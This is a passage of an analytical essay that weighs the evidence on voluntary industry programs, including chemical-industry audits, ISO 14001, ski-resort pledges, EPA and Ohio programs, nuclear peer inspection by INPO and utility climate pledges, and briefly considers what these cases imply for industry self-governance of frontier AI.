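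Government rules had also come to cover most of Responsible Care's original activities, rising from 13 percent in 1988 to 75 percent by 2002, according to an estimate that Vidovic and colleagues cite. When the law already requires a plant to do something and a government inspector may check, a private audit of the same thing adds little.

Timing could have hidden part of a real effect, but not all of it. Members knew from 2002 that the audits were coming, and some may have prepared early. Others may not have faced an auditor until 2007, though the draft studies count every member as certified from 2005. Suppose the audits lead a plant to cut its releases from 100 tons to 90, and a study compares 1996–2004 with 2005–2010. If the plant made the cut in 2003, its average for the earlier period would be 97.8 tons, and the estimated effect would be −7.8 tons instead of −10. If it made the cut in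 2008, its average for the later period would be 95 tons, and the estimate would be −5.

The 2013 draft contains a hint of a late effect. The model that lets the effect vary by year estimates that certification lowered members' releases by about 11 to 12 percent in 2009 and 2010, relative to other plants'. Perhaps management systems take a few years to work. But the deep recession that began in 2008 could also explain the drop, because members were concentrated in basic chemicals, where production may have fallen further than in paint or pharmaceuticals. Adjusting for yearly changes common to all plants would not remove that difference.

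Li and colleagues report that the association refused, despite repeated calls and emails, to say which firms had belonged from 2002 to 2004. They assumed that firms on the membership lists for both 2001 and 2005 had stayed throughout. The comparison leaves out companies that resigned rather than face an auditor.

### ISO 14001

The International Organization for Standardization launched the ISO 14001 standard in 1996. To qualify, a plant reviews its environmental practices, draws up a plan, makes particular people responsible and sets out how it will correct problems. A company may declare that it meets the standard, but the organization encourages companies to hire an outside auditor, who issues a certificate and returns every year. The standard sets no limits on emissions, and a plant with a poor legal record can qualify if it commits to improving.

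Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, cite a range of $25,000 to over $100,000 per plant for setting up the system and passing the first audit. The auditor may also discover violations that a regulator could punish. In return, the company gets a well-known badge. Potoski and Prakash think auditors keep members from shirking, while the management system catches violations caused by ignorance of the rules.

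They tested this on 3,709 US plants regulated under the Clean Air Act, 151 of which had a certificate by the end of 2001. The outcome was the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a plant as breaking air pollution rules. This measure has an advantage over the TRI because government officials decide a plant's status, rather than the plant reporting it. But it only shows whether plants obeyed the law, and most voluntary programs ask for more than that.

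Potoski and Prakash modeled which plants sought certification, then used that model to correct the comparison of compliance records. They estimated that certification cut the share of time a plant spent in violation by 7.7 percentage points, or about four weeks a year. The 95 percent interval runs from 1 to 14 points.

The raw gap between certified and other plants was much smaller than the estimated effect. Certified plants were in violation 11.4 percent of the time and other plants 12.5 percent. The estimate therefore implies that certified plants would have been in violation about 19 percent of the time without the certificate. The raw gap is also uncertain, because the paper gives 11.4 percent as the average for the whole sample too, which can't be right if the other plants, 96 percent of the sample, averaged 12.5 percent.

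The correction for self-selection uses each plant's toxicity-weighted emissions in 1995 and 1996 as an instrument. Potoski and Prakash assume that these emissions affected a plant's later compliance only by making certification more or less likely. They argue that air rules mostly specify equipment and paperwork, so a plant can emit a lot and still comply. But a plant with high emissions usually has more equipment to maintain and more permit conditions to meet, so it has more chances to break a rule. They also say the result does not depend on the instrument, because it holds when emissions enter the compliance equation directly. But then the correction depends entirely on the assumption that unmeasured factors follow a bell-shaped distribution, the same assumption that produced impossible accident rates for Responsible Care.

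Inspectors may also record fewer violations at certified plants because they trust the certificate and look less hard, even if the plants behave no better. Potoski and Prakash interviewed nine state and federal regulators, all of whom saw ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment to the environment, and one called it the "gold standard" among such programs. The study adjusts for inspections in 1995 and 1996 but not in 2000 and 2001, when the outcome was measured. Some plants also got their certificates during those two years, so part of their record predates the certificate.

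The evidence on pollution is split. Early surveys reported that certified companies cut waste, but Vidovic and colleagues point out that one survey included no uncertified companies, and that in others the respondents were probably the managers who had decided on certification. Two later studies, a separate 2005 paper by Potoski and Prakash and Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* (2006), compared certified plants with others over time and found that certified plants reduced emissions more. Toffel examined thousands of US manufacturing plants and found that ISO 14001 attracted plants that already had better environmental records, and that they improved further after adopting it. He attributes the contrast with earlier programs to independent verification.

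King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) instead found a weak negative relationship between certification and improvement in emissions, according to Vidovic and colleagues. Certification was mainly a sign to outsiders that a plant was working on its management system. Darnall and Kim (2012), in *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements*, still described researchers as divided.

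A plant can have a management system without a certificate. Suppose plants with no system release 100 tons each, while plants with a system release 90, whether or not an auditor has certified it. Certified plants would then release less on average than all other plants, even though the auditor contributed nothing. King's later account fits this possibility. He writes that the same 2005 research found Responsible Care's members more likely than before to have management systems that reduced the generation of toxic chemicals (Tuck School of Business). The research appeared in the year the compulsory audits began. To isolate the auditor's contribution, a study has to compare certified systems with similar uncertified ones.

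The studies also disagree about which plants sought certification. In Potoski and Prakash's data, the plants with the lowest emissions were the least likely to seek it, and plants that had broken the rules about half the time were more likely to join than those that always or never complied. Toffel found that better performers joined. Both studies adjusted statistically for such differences, but without knowing which kind of plant tended to join, it is hard to tell whether any remaining error would make certification look more or less effective than it was.

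### Ski resorts without auditors

The US ski industry's Sustainable Slopes program had no auditors. The National Ski Areas Association founded it in 2000 with help from EPA, the Forest Service and other agencies, and by 2004 it had 177 members. Its charter encourages resorts to take steps such as saving water and energy and protecting wildlife, but does not require them to (Needham and Little 2013). The program set no specific performance standards and had no penalty for poor performance (High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action*).

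Ski resorts had reasons to want a better reputation with the government. According to *Is greener whiter?* (Rivera 2011), many western ski areas operate on national forest land, and the Forest Service was considering new limits on their expansion in the late 1990s. An earlier study, *Is Greener Whiter?* (Rivera and De Leon 2004), found that western resorts were more likely to join the program if they faced closer federal oversight and stronger environmental pressure in their state. Members had lower environmental ratings than non-members, which Rivera and De Leon blamed on a program design that did nothing to prevent opportunism.

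Rivera, de Leon and Koerber studied the program again in 2006, after its first five years. They found no evidence that members performed better than non-members, according to Li and colleagues.

The ratings came from the Ski Area Citizens' Coalition, a group of environmental organizations that grades resorts every year. The ski industry called these data inappropriate, and the researchers answered that no other third-party information existed (SAM Magazine's *Academics, areas differ on Sustainable Slopes* (2004)). Both sides had a point. In its own report for 2003, the association credited resorts with cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 322 million pounds, but it relied on what 62 resorts said about themselves and did not estimate what they would have done without the program.

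The coalition's grades reflected its own priorities, especially its concern about expansion. In the 2003–2004 scorecard, which covered 76 western resorts, Vail came last mainly because it had opened a large new area of skiing in 1999 and 2000 (High Country News' *Ski areas get greener*). A spokesman for Northstar, a California resort that received an F, complained that the system penalized any development, even housing near the slopes that would save employees and skiers a drive (Los Angeles Times' *In certain surveys on ski resorts, it's not easy being green*). Some resorts didn't cooperate with the survey, so the graders may also have known less about them.

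These priorities matter because resorts that wanted to expand had the most to gain from the Forest Service's goodwill. Members could therefore have received lower ratings than other resorts even if the program improved their practices.

Researchers could have removed such lasting differences by comparing each resort's rating before and after it joined. But the 2004 study used ratings from 2001 and 2002, after the program had begun, so it can't show whether the program made any resort better or worse. It does show that a Sustainable Slopes logo was a poor guide to how campaigners would grade a resort, which is useful to a skier choosing where to go.

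The Sustainable Slopes case also doesn't show how much auditors matter on their own, because the program lacked standards and penalties too. An auditor who visited a resort could have confirmed only that it had signed the charter. The association considered adding tiers in 2005 to recognize better performers (SAM Magazine's *Clearing the air on Sustainable Slopes*). More than 200 resorts now endorse the program, which offers pledges, badges and grants (NSAA's *Sustainable Slopes*).

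### Pooling the studies

In *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Darnall and Sides (2008) pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis to test whether certification made a difference. Overall, they found no sign that participants improved more than non-participants. Pooling helps in this field because many single studies are too imprecise to detect a modest effect.

Meta-analysis does less to settle the question about auditors. If a meta-analysis covers thousands of firms in six programs, it still has only six observations of program design. Programs with auditors also differ from those without in their sponsors, industries and dates, so the pooled comparison has the same problem as comparing ISO 14001 with Responsible Care. Pooling also cannot remove a bias that the original studies share. If most of them compare large polluters with small ones and adjust poorly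 for the difference, their average will be precise but wrong. In 2008, nobody had yet published an evaluation of Responsible Care's certification rule, the only case here in which an existing program added auditors.

Reviews of audited labels for goods and services are no more encouraging. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, identified 37 relevant studies. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and 6 of those found environmental or social benefits. Some of the other 8 may have been too small to detect a benefit, but certification doesn't guarantee one.

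### What an auditor would have to check

An auditor can only hold a company to what the program asks of it. A program that aims to lower emissions therefore needs auditors to check emissions, which Responsible Care still does not require. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 of its members' plants undergo outside audits, but the council does not verify the environmental data it publishes. The 2024 edition showed a 2 percent rise in hazardous air pollutants, with 14 percent more plants reporting, a year before the council reported the 6 percent fall since 2017. An auditor could establish how much of that change was real by checking the measurements at a fixed list of plants.

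The figures then need to be judged against a standard that the company did not set. This may be why the most favorable result for ISO 14001 is for compliance with the law, where the government had already written the standard and the management system only had to help the plant meet it. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would work as well under weaker regulation.

A program also needs consequences for bad results. In 33/50, EPA could see without auditors which companies had broken their pledges, but those companies faced no penalty. The nuclear industry's safety institute, by contrast, was backed by a federal regulator. None of the three programs examined here combined an outside check of measured results with a fixed target and a penalty for missing it. Their record is therefore evidence against relying on audits of paperwork, but it offers little evidence about how a stricter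 kind of audit would perform.

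## Programs backed by a regulator

A program without penalties of its own may still work if firms believe the government will impose binding rules when they break their promises. This regulatory threat may give firms a stronger reason to act than a certificate does, but it also makes it harder to tell what the program itself achieved.

### Acting to head off a rule

A firm may cut pollution early to prepare for a rule, since limits on a chemical have little effect on a plant that has already stopped using it. Firms may also cut pollution to show the government that the rule is unnecessary, but any single firm has only a weak motive to do this because the whole industry shares the benefit. Suppose a rule would cost each of 100 firms $1 million, and one firm can lower the chance of the rule by half a percentage point if it spends $50,000 on a voluntary cut. The cut saves the industry an expected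 $500,000, but the firm gains only $5,000 of that, so it would rather let others act. A trade association can try to solve this problem by organizing a program.

Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009) review the theory on the threat of regulation in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*. Firms are likely to cut pollution less than a rule would require if the threat is weak, but the results come closer to those of the best possible regulation if it is strong. They also cite Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, who found that toxic releases fell faster in states with more members of conservation groups, where new rules were presumably more likely.

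The threat applies to both members and non-members, so both may improve. Suppose plants would emit 100 tons each without the threat, and the threat leads non-members to cut to 70 tons and members to 65. Comparing the two groups gives an estimated program effect of 5 tons. That estimate is correct if the threat would have been just as strong without the program, but too low if the program made the threat credible by giving officials a target to hold the industry to. The comparison can also overstate the program's effect. If the most threatened firms are the most likely to join, they may cut more than others for reasons unrelated to membership.

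A program that heads off a rule may leave more pollution than the rule would have. If the rule would have brought every plant down to 50 tons, members emitting 65 tons would be polluting more than they would have under the rule, even though they pollute less than non-members. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the report of the national commission on the 2010 BP oil spill, describes a possible example. American electric utilities opposed regulation of toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary "Action Plan", and EPA backed away from regulating. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Nobody can say for certain that a rule would have prevented the spill, but a study of which utilities followed the plan would not have examined that possibility.

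### The Strategic Goals Program

Metal finishers treat the surfaces of metal parts, for instance by plating them. In 1995 EPA proposed new limits on wastewater from plants that make metal products and machinery, including metal finishers, and in 2001 it proposed a stricter version. The final rule, in 2003, exempted metal finishers because EPA found that the limits would close half of the shops that do finishing work for other firms. The industry's main trade association called the exemption "the achievement of a generation", as Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2007) report in an earlier version of their study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*.

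While the threat lasted, EPA and the trade associations ran the Strategic Goals Program, from the end of 1997 to 2002. Members promised to meet seven goals by 2002, measured against a 1992 baseline. The goals included a 90 percent cut in releases of organic chemicals, a 50 percent cut in metals released to air and water, and a 50 percent cut in water use. Members got free audits and technical help. An independent center tracked their progress and showed them how they compared with one another, but did not identify individual plants to EPA. In all, 550 plants joined, most of them in 2000 or later.

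Brouhle and colleagues studied 199 plants that reported to the TRI, 65 of which had joined the program before 2000. They excluded plants that joined later. The table gives average yearly air emissions per plant in pounds, calculated from their figures.

| | 1995–1996 | 2002–2003 | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 members | 4,030 | 3,343 | −17 |
| 134 non-members | 8,885 | 4,868 | −45 |

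Non-members made much larger cuts, but a few big polluters dominate their average. The dirtiest fifth of non-members emitted about 39,000 pounds each in 1996, twice as much as the dirtiest fifth of members. Among the cleanest three fifths, the two groups' emissions were almost identical.

To separate membership from the threat, Brouhle and colleagues used the fact that the proposed rule covered only some chemicals, so some plants had more to fear from it than others. The rule concerned water, but the same solvents, acids and metals also escape into the air. In simplified form, their model is

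change in log emissions = a × predicted chance of joining + b × change in the share of emissions that the rule would cover + other traits

The analysis uses the predicted chance of joining instead of actual membership to deal with self-selection. If plants were reacting to the threat, they should have cut the chemicals the rule would cover more than other chemicals. The covered chemicals' share of emissions would then have fallen along with total emissions, making b positive. The table gives the estimates for total air emissions.

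| | Whole period | 1995–1996 to 1999–2000 | 1999–2000 to 2002–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership (a) | −1.34 | +1.93 | −2.97 |
| Threat (b) | +3.12 | +4.11 | +2.01 |

Every estimate is statistically significant except the effect of membership over the whole period. Brouhle and colleagues conclude that the program yielded "little, if any" extra reduction, and that the threat led both members and non-members to cut emissions.

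The study did not detect an effect of membership, but it could have missed a very large one, so its conclusion is too strong. The estimate of −1.34 implies that a plant certain to join would emit 74 percent less than a plant certain not to, with a 95 percent interval from 95 percent less to 53 percent more.

The evidence on the threat has a different weakness because the measure of the threat depends partly on the outcome. Suppose a plant emits 50 pounds of chemicals that the rule would cover and 50 pounds of others. If it cuts the covered chemicals to 25 pounds, its total emissions fall to 75 pounds and the covered share falls from 50 to 33 percent. Both fall whether the plant feared the rule or just found a cheaper solvent. The positive b shows that changes in emissions came mostly from the covered chemicals. A threat would produce that pattern, but so could other causes. The measure also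 misses any pressure that all plants felt equally.

A plant's share at the start of the period is a safer measure, because later cuts cannot affect it. Brouhle and colleagues used it to study which plants joined. Their results are some evidence that the threat of the rule brought plants into the program. In the smaller of their two samples, a plant whose emissions all came from chemicals that the rule would cover was 17 to 20 percentage points more likely to join than a plant with none. The larger sample showed no significant difference.

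### Slow at first, faster later

Brouhle and colleagues split the period and found that members reduced emissions by less than non-members before 2000 and by more afterwards. If the program had given members useful knowledge that later spread to everyone else, one would expect the opposite. They suggest that members, which were relatively clean, had already made the easy cuts and needed time to find others. They also suggest that members tried harder after EPA proposed the stricter rule in 2001, to show that the program made it unnecessary. Members had also promised to meet their goals by 2002, which may be another reason for the later reductions.

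The sizes of these effects are hard to believe, though. The estimates imply that emissions at a plant with a 60 percent chance of joining roughly doubled by 2000 relative to those at a plant with a 20 percent chance, then fell by about 70 percent in the next three years.

One likely cause is that the program's effect is hard to separate from that of the trade association that promoted it. Four fifths of the program's members belonged to the association, compared with about a third of plants outside the program. Belonging to the association raised a plant's chance of joining the program by about 36 percentage points. With the early-period estimate of 1.93 for the effect of joining, that implies log emissions 0.69 higher (0.36 × 1.93). But the model also includes a separate effect of belonging to the association, estimated at −0.67, which cancels almost all of that increase. In the later period,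 both signs reverse and the effects again mostly cancel.

The predicted chance of joining also depends heavily on how much people in a state gave to environmental groups. Brouhle and colleagues assume that the level of giving affected emissions only by encouraging plants to join, though they allow changes in giving to affect emissions directly. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that releases fell faster where conservation groups were stronger, which suggests that the assumption about levels is wrong. The shift over time may be real, but Brouhle and colleagues' study is weak evidence for it.

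### Ohio's letters

Ohio started the Tox-Minus Initiative without having proposed any rule. The state regularly ranked among the most polluted in the TRI and wanted a better image. It did not threaten regulation in its recruitment materials, but Griffiths and colleagues thought plants might expect it if the program failed. Participants received publicity and technical help, and the state promised that its advisers would not pass on what they saw to its inspectors. Fifty-three plants in the TRI joined. All of them reported on their progress in the first year, but only 42 did in the second.

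Nine of the 53 had joined without an invitation, and many invited plants had declined. Griffiths and colleagues could therefore use a method called a triple difference to estimate the effects of the invitation and of joining separately. It adds three effects: one for receiving an invitation, one for joining, and one for doing both. The table shows the results for their matched sample, using yearly data with fixed effects. The figures are changes in yearly air emissions per plant, in pounds, after the program began, relative to plants that neither received an invitation nor joined.

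| | Invited | Not invited |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | −890,000 | −579,000 |
| Did not join | −708,000 | 0 |

An invitation alone came with a cut of 708,000 pounds, and invited plants that joined cut only about 182,000 more. Griffiths and colleagues therefore think the regulator's attention may have mattered more than the program.

The groups behind these figures are very small. Only 7 plants in the sample joined without an invitation, and only about 14 of the matched plants neither joined nor received one. Those 14 are the baseline for every other figure in the table. The effects also disappear in proportional terms, where the estimate for the invitation is almost exactly zero. Plants outside manufacturing, many of them power stations, each cut about a million pounds more than manufacturers did, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the program. The model adjusts for this difference, but an average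 in pounds across large and small plants is still fragile.

Griffiths and colleagues also looked for signs that plants feared stricter rules. Participants cut pollutants regulated under the Clean Air Act by more than non-participants did, both in pounds and proportionally, though the proportional difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. That fits with plants joining to keep regulators satisfied. But plants that released mostly regulated pollutants made larger cuts in pounds whether or not they joined, so existing law may explain much of the decline.

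Comparing plants just above and just below the cutoff for the top 100 would have better isolated the effect of the letter. Griffiths and colleagues considered this, but only 21 invited plants had between half and twice the emissions of the hundredth plant, and just 10 of those joined. They also could not reproduce the state's list from the TRI, which suggests that officials used other criteria too.

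### Inspection by peers in nuclear power

The US nuclear industry went much further than the metal finishers or Ohio's plants. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO worked around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

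INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing its report. It examined equipment and how people worked, and watched operators deal with simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to aim only at meeting the items on a list.

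INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5 and did not publish the grades. Once a year, its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Bad grades also made insurance more expensive. The utilities' mutual insurer could look at the grades in INPO's office and charged lower premiums to sites with the best ones. It required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no utility ever tried to go without INPO membership.

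The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant, backed INPO. King and Lenox found this kind of backing missing in Responsible Care. INPO met the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. From December 1984, for example, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant shut. A panel convened by INPO later condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

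*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, makes the best-known case that INPO succeeded. Rees argues that one bad operator could ruin the whole industry, which gave every utility a reason to care how the others ran their plants. Before the accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Rees credits INPO with being a major force behind the improvement in safety and calls its method "communitarian regulation", which relied on shared standards of professional conduct and on executives' concern for their standing among their peers. The Union of Concerned Scientists has faulted INPO for inspecting some plants with too little skepticism and has questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

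### When everyone joins

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that every US utility that ran or was building a nuclear plant had joined INPO by the end of 1980. This leaves no non-members to compare with members, which difference-in-differences and matching both require. Fixed effects would not help either. Every utility joined at nearly the same time, so the effect of membership could not be separated from the effect of anything else that changed then.

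Much changed at that time. The NRC ordered new training and control-room redesigns, and inspected plants more often. In the late 1980s it kept some plants shut for years. The number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988. In 1988 the NRC also began requiring probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how likely each possible failure is and what it would cause. A study described in UCLA Anderson Review found benefits from this change alone.

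David and colleagues measured how safety changed by tracking unplanned shutdowns at 47 reactors from 1976 to 1991. Most of these shutdowns begin when a safety system suddenly stops the reactor. Such a stop strains the equipment, so frequent stops make a serious accident more likely. The data contain 5,349 periods of operation between shutdowns. By a rough calculation from these data, unplanned shutdowns per year of operation fell from about 10 in 1976–1979 to 7.5 in 1980–1985 and 4.2 in 1986–1991.

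Those raw rates can mislead, because a reactor's risk of a shutdown depends on how recently it has had maintenance. David and colleagues therefore used a model of this form:

risk of an unplanned shutdown = common risk after so many days of running × plant's own factor in that period × adjustment for recent maintenance

After this adjustment, most of the decline came after 1985, mainly at plants that were high-risk before the accident. Most low- and moderate-risk plants showed no significant improvement.

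This pattern is consistent with INPO's pressure on weak performers taking years to build. The NRC's long shutdowns of badly run plants could also explain it, and some of the worst plants might have improved anyway after a run of bad luck. David and colleagues describe the reforms as "NRC-led" and say only that the reductions followed the reforms.

Later figures have the same problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that unplanned shutdowns fell nearly tenfold between 1985, when there were about 530, and 2007, and mentions its own improved methods alongside the trend. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the commission's current chair, Ho Nieh, instead credits INPO with making today's level of safety possible. Camacho also cites 1998 modeling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and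 higher output to INPO. Because no utilities were outside INPO, such a model must rely on assumptions about how plants would have run without it.

The absence of another accident like Three Mile Island is even weaker evidence. If the risk of such an accident had stayed at 1 in 5,000 per reactor each year, about 100 reactors running for 46 years would still have had a 40 percent chance of avoiding one.

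After states restructured their electricity markets, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors and the others, and found that safety improved after the sales. Both groups belonged to INPO throughout, so the comparison can't measure INPO's effect. But it shows that owners' financial incentives also affected safety, and that peer inspection had left room for improvement.

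A similar study of INPO could use the fact that its inspections reach different plants in different years. If shutdowns fell at plants after each visit, compared with plants still waiting for theirs, that would be evidence that inspections help. This comparison would miss any effect INPO had on all plants at once, such as from knowing that inspectors would eventually come. Testing whether plants improve after a bad grade would be harder, because INPO keeps the grades secret.

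It may soon be possible to compare INPO members with non-members. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors has joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers, though some others say they may. But the comparison would suffer from self-selection, because the non-members chose not to join, and they are also building different kinds of reactors. The NRC is also planning fewer inspections, partly because its chair thinks the industry's own safety culture is strong. If safety declined afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether weaker regulation or lower membership caused it.

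### From reactors to AI

People who write about AI governance often look to nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this work. Some researchers study the NRC as a model for an AI regulator, and others study nuclear liability law and the reporting of accidents and near misses.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) focuses on what industries did for themselves, drawing four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. It concludes that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function in governing the most advanced AI systems. Such initiatives can use developers' own expertise and money to deal with new risks without burdening firms too heavily. The paper uses these lessons to make five recommendations for industry consortia and two for national regulators. The consortia include the Frontier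 Model Forum, which several leading AI developers founded in 2023, and a consortium linked to the US AI Safety Institute.

Simpson and colleagues write that industry consortia in aviation and nuclear power "have been key to improving safety outcomes". They rely on regulatory documents, expert assessments, industry reports, incident statistics and case histories. Only the incident statistics measure safety directly. In nuclear power, they cannot separate INPO's effect from the effects of the NRC, new training or better equipment, so the case that INPO improved safety rests almost entirely on history.

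History can still be good evidence of how an institution works. At Peach Bottom, competent inspectors from the industry found a serious problem, reported it, and helped remove the managers responsible. This makes it more plausible that INPO improved safety, but it doesn't show by how much, and one dramatic case may not be typical. The case also shows that peer inspection can have consequences when inspectors have access to the plant and a regulator can close it.

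But INPO has never operated without the NRC, so its history offers no direct evidence of what a consortium of AI developers would achieve without a regulator. The commission on the BP oil spill also thought INPO would be hard to copy in the oil industry, because oil companies use more varied technology and guard it from competitors. AI developers also compete directly and keep much of their technology secret, so they may be as reluctant as oil companies to let rivals' staff inspect their work.

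## Voluntary climate pledges by utilities, manufacturers and banks

American electric utilities joined their first climate program to avoid regulation, much as the metal finishers joined theirs. In 1993 President Clinton promised to bring US greenhouse gas emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration considered emission limits with tradable credits. Utilities had a lot to lose, because generating electricity produced about 40 percent of the country's carbon dioxide. Their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, helped the Department of Energy set up a voluntary program called Climate Challenge. The department wrote on the program's website that "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

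The program had few requirements, according to Delmas and Montes-Sancho's *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (2009). Each utility chose its own goal for 2000, reported on its progress every year and could leave without penalty. Utilities signed 124 agreements, covering about 60 percent of the industry's 1990 carbon emissions. The industry's carbon dioxide emissions still rose 20 percent, from 2.06 billion tons in 1990 to 2.48 billion in 1999, according to NRDC, an environmental advocacy group. But demand for electricity was also growing, and emissions might have risen faster without the program.

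### Early and late joiners

The first comparison of members with non-members covered 50 large utilities over only the program's first two years, and found no significant difference in how much the two groups cut emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho extended the comparison through the year 2000 and to 132 utilities, which produced 61 percent of the country's electricity. Sixty-two of these utilities helped negotiate the program's terms and signed at a ceremony in March 1995. Another 21 joined later, and 49 never joined.

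The early joiners were more likely to be among the largest sellers in their states and to belong to the trade association. Their states' members of Congress voted for environmental bills more often. The early joiners had also spent more on air pollution controls before the program, while the late joiners had spent less than even the utilities that never joined.

By the time the late joiners signed, staying out of the program could be embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a nonprofit group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because the company hadn't joined. A late joiner might also have thought the program could succeed without it. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that members' pledges already amounted to almost half the cuts the United States had promised at the 1992 world environmental summit.

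Delmas and Montes-Sancho first predicted each utility's chance of joining early, late or not at all, then used those chances to explain its emissions:

emissions per megawatt-hour = a × chance of joining early + b × chance of joining late + other traits

A second version used a single chance of joining at any time. The table gives the estimates in tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour.

| | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
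|---|---|---|
| All members | −0.06 | −0.35 to +0.24 |
| Early joiners | −0.49 | −0.84 to −0.13 |
| Late joiners | +0.19 | −0.24 to +0.63 |

Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that early joiners made real emissions cuts and that late joiners cooperated only "symbolically". Other researchers call similar behavior free riding.

A program's average effect can hide this kind of split. Suppose 60 firms found a program and each cuts emissions by 10 percent more than it otherwise would have. Then 140 others join for the badge and change nothing. The average effect drops from 10 percent to 3, so a study with a margin of error of 4 points would no longer detect it. The program still prevents as much pollution as before, because the founders are making the same cuts. But membership is now a poorer guide to a firm's behavior, and the founders may eventually lose interest in making cuts when firms that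 change nothing share the same reputation.

But that explanation doesn't fit Climate Challenge very well, because late joiners were only a quarter of the members in the sample. If early joiners emitted 0.49 tons less and late joiners 0.19 tons more, members overall should have emitted about 0.31 tons less on average, not 0.06. Most of the gap must come from differences between the two statistical models.

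The estimate for early joiners is also too large. Delmas and Montes-Sancho apply it to a utility that emitted 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 and get 0.204 tons in 2000, a fall of 70 percent that they describe as 14.1 percent. Their model holds constant the share of electricity generated from fossil fuels, which was 78 percent for the average utility. Even if such a utility had replaced all its coal plants with efficient gas plants, which emit roughly 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour, it would still have emitted about 0.3.

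A likely reason is that the model does not adjust for emissions before the program. A utility that burned gas instead of coal in 1994 and kept doing so would appear to have responded to Climate Challenge. The early joiners may also have planned their cuts anyway. The Department of Energy had suggested that members might later get credit for reductions under a mandatory system, which gave utilities that were already cutting emissions a reason to sign up quickly.

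The study is therefore weak evidence that the first members made an extra effort. Bi and Khanna's findings on 33/50 give the idea some support. They found significant cuts only among plants that joined in the first year, though that estimate was also implausibly large. Evaluators can at least report results by date of joining. Delmas and Montes-Sancho recommend that programs offer different levels of membership based on performance.

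### Manufacturers' energy bills

Manufacturers had a similar program, Climate Wise, which EPA ran from 1993 until about 2000. Members estimated their emissions in a base year, listed the steps they would take and set a goal for 2000. EPA offered them free telephone advice from energy experts and public recognition. Congress had also told the Department of Energy to open a register where any organization could report its greenhouse gas reductions. The register was called 1605(b), after a section of the Energy Policy Act of 1992.

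Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007), in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, evaluated Climate Wise and the register using confidential Census Bureau records on individual manufacturing plants. The records gave each plant's sales, location, industry and spending on fuel and electricity, whether or not its owner had joined either program. Morgenstern and colleagues linked 377 of Climate Wise's 671 participants to 2,311 plants, and 83 of the register's 383 participants to 1,791 plants. Participants' plants were much larger than average but made up only about 1 percent of the plants in the census, which left a very large number of other plants to search for similar ones.

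Morgenstern and colleagues compared participants with matched non-participants. Non-participants have no joining date, so it is unclear which years to compare. The researchers therefore estimated, for each year, the chance that a plant that had not yet joined would do so, based on its sales, energy spending, growth, region and industry. They paired each new participant with the non-participant whose chance that year was closest, then compared how the two plants' energy spending changed over the next one, two and three years. If a participant's electricity bill rose from $1 million to $1.04 million while its match's rose from $1 million to $1.10 million, the estimated effect would be a reduction of about 5.5 percent.

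*The performance of industrial sector voluntary climate programs* (Pizer, Morgenstern and Shih, 2011), the published version, finds that any reduction in fuel and electricity spending was at most 10 percent and probably less than 5 percent.

| | Fuel spending | Electricity spending |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Wise | No significant effect | 3–5 percent higher, gone after two years |
| 1605(b) | No significant effect | 4–8 percent lower, for at least three years |

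Even the reduction among 1605(b) participants is uncertain. In the 2007 draft, Morgenstern and colleagues tried many versions of the matching, and only 6 of the 36 median estimates for electricity were statistically significant. Most organizations in the register also belonged to other government programs, so the reduction may be due to those programs. The rise in electricity spending under Climate Wise may mean that plants replaced fuel with electricity, or that the matching didn't fully account for participants' faster growth.

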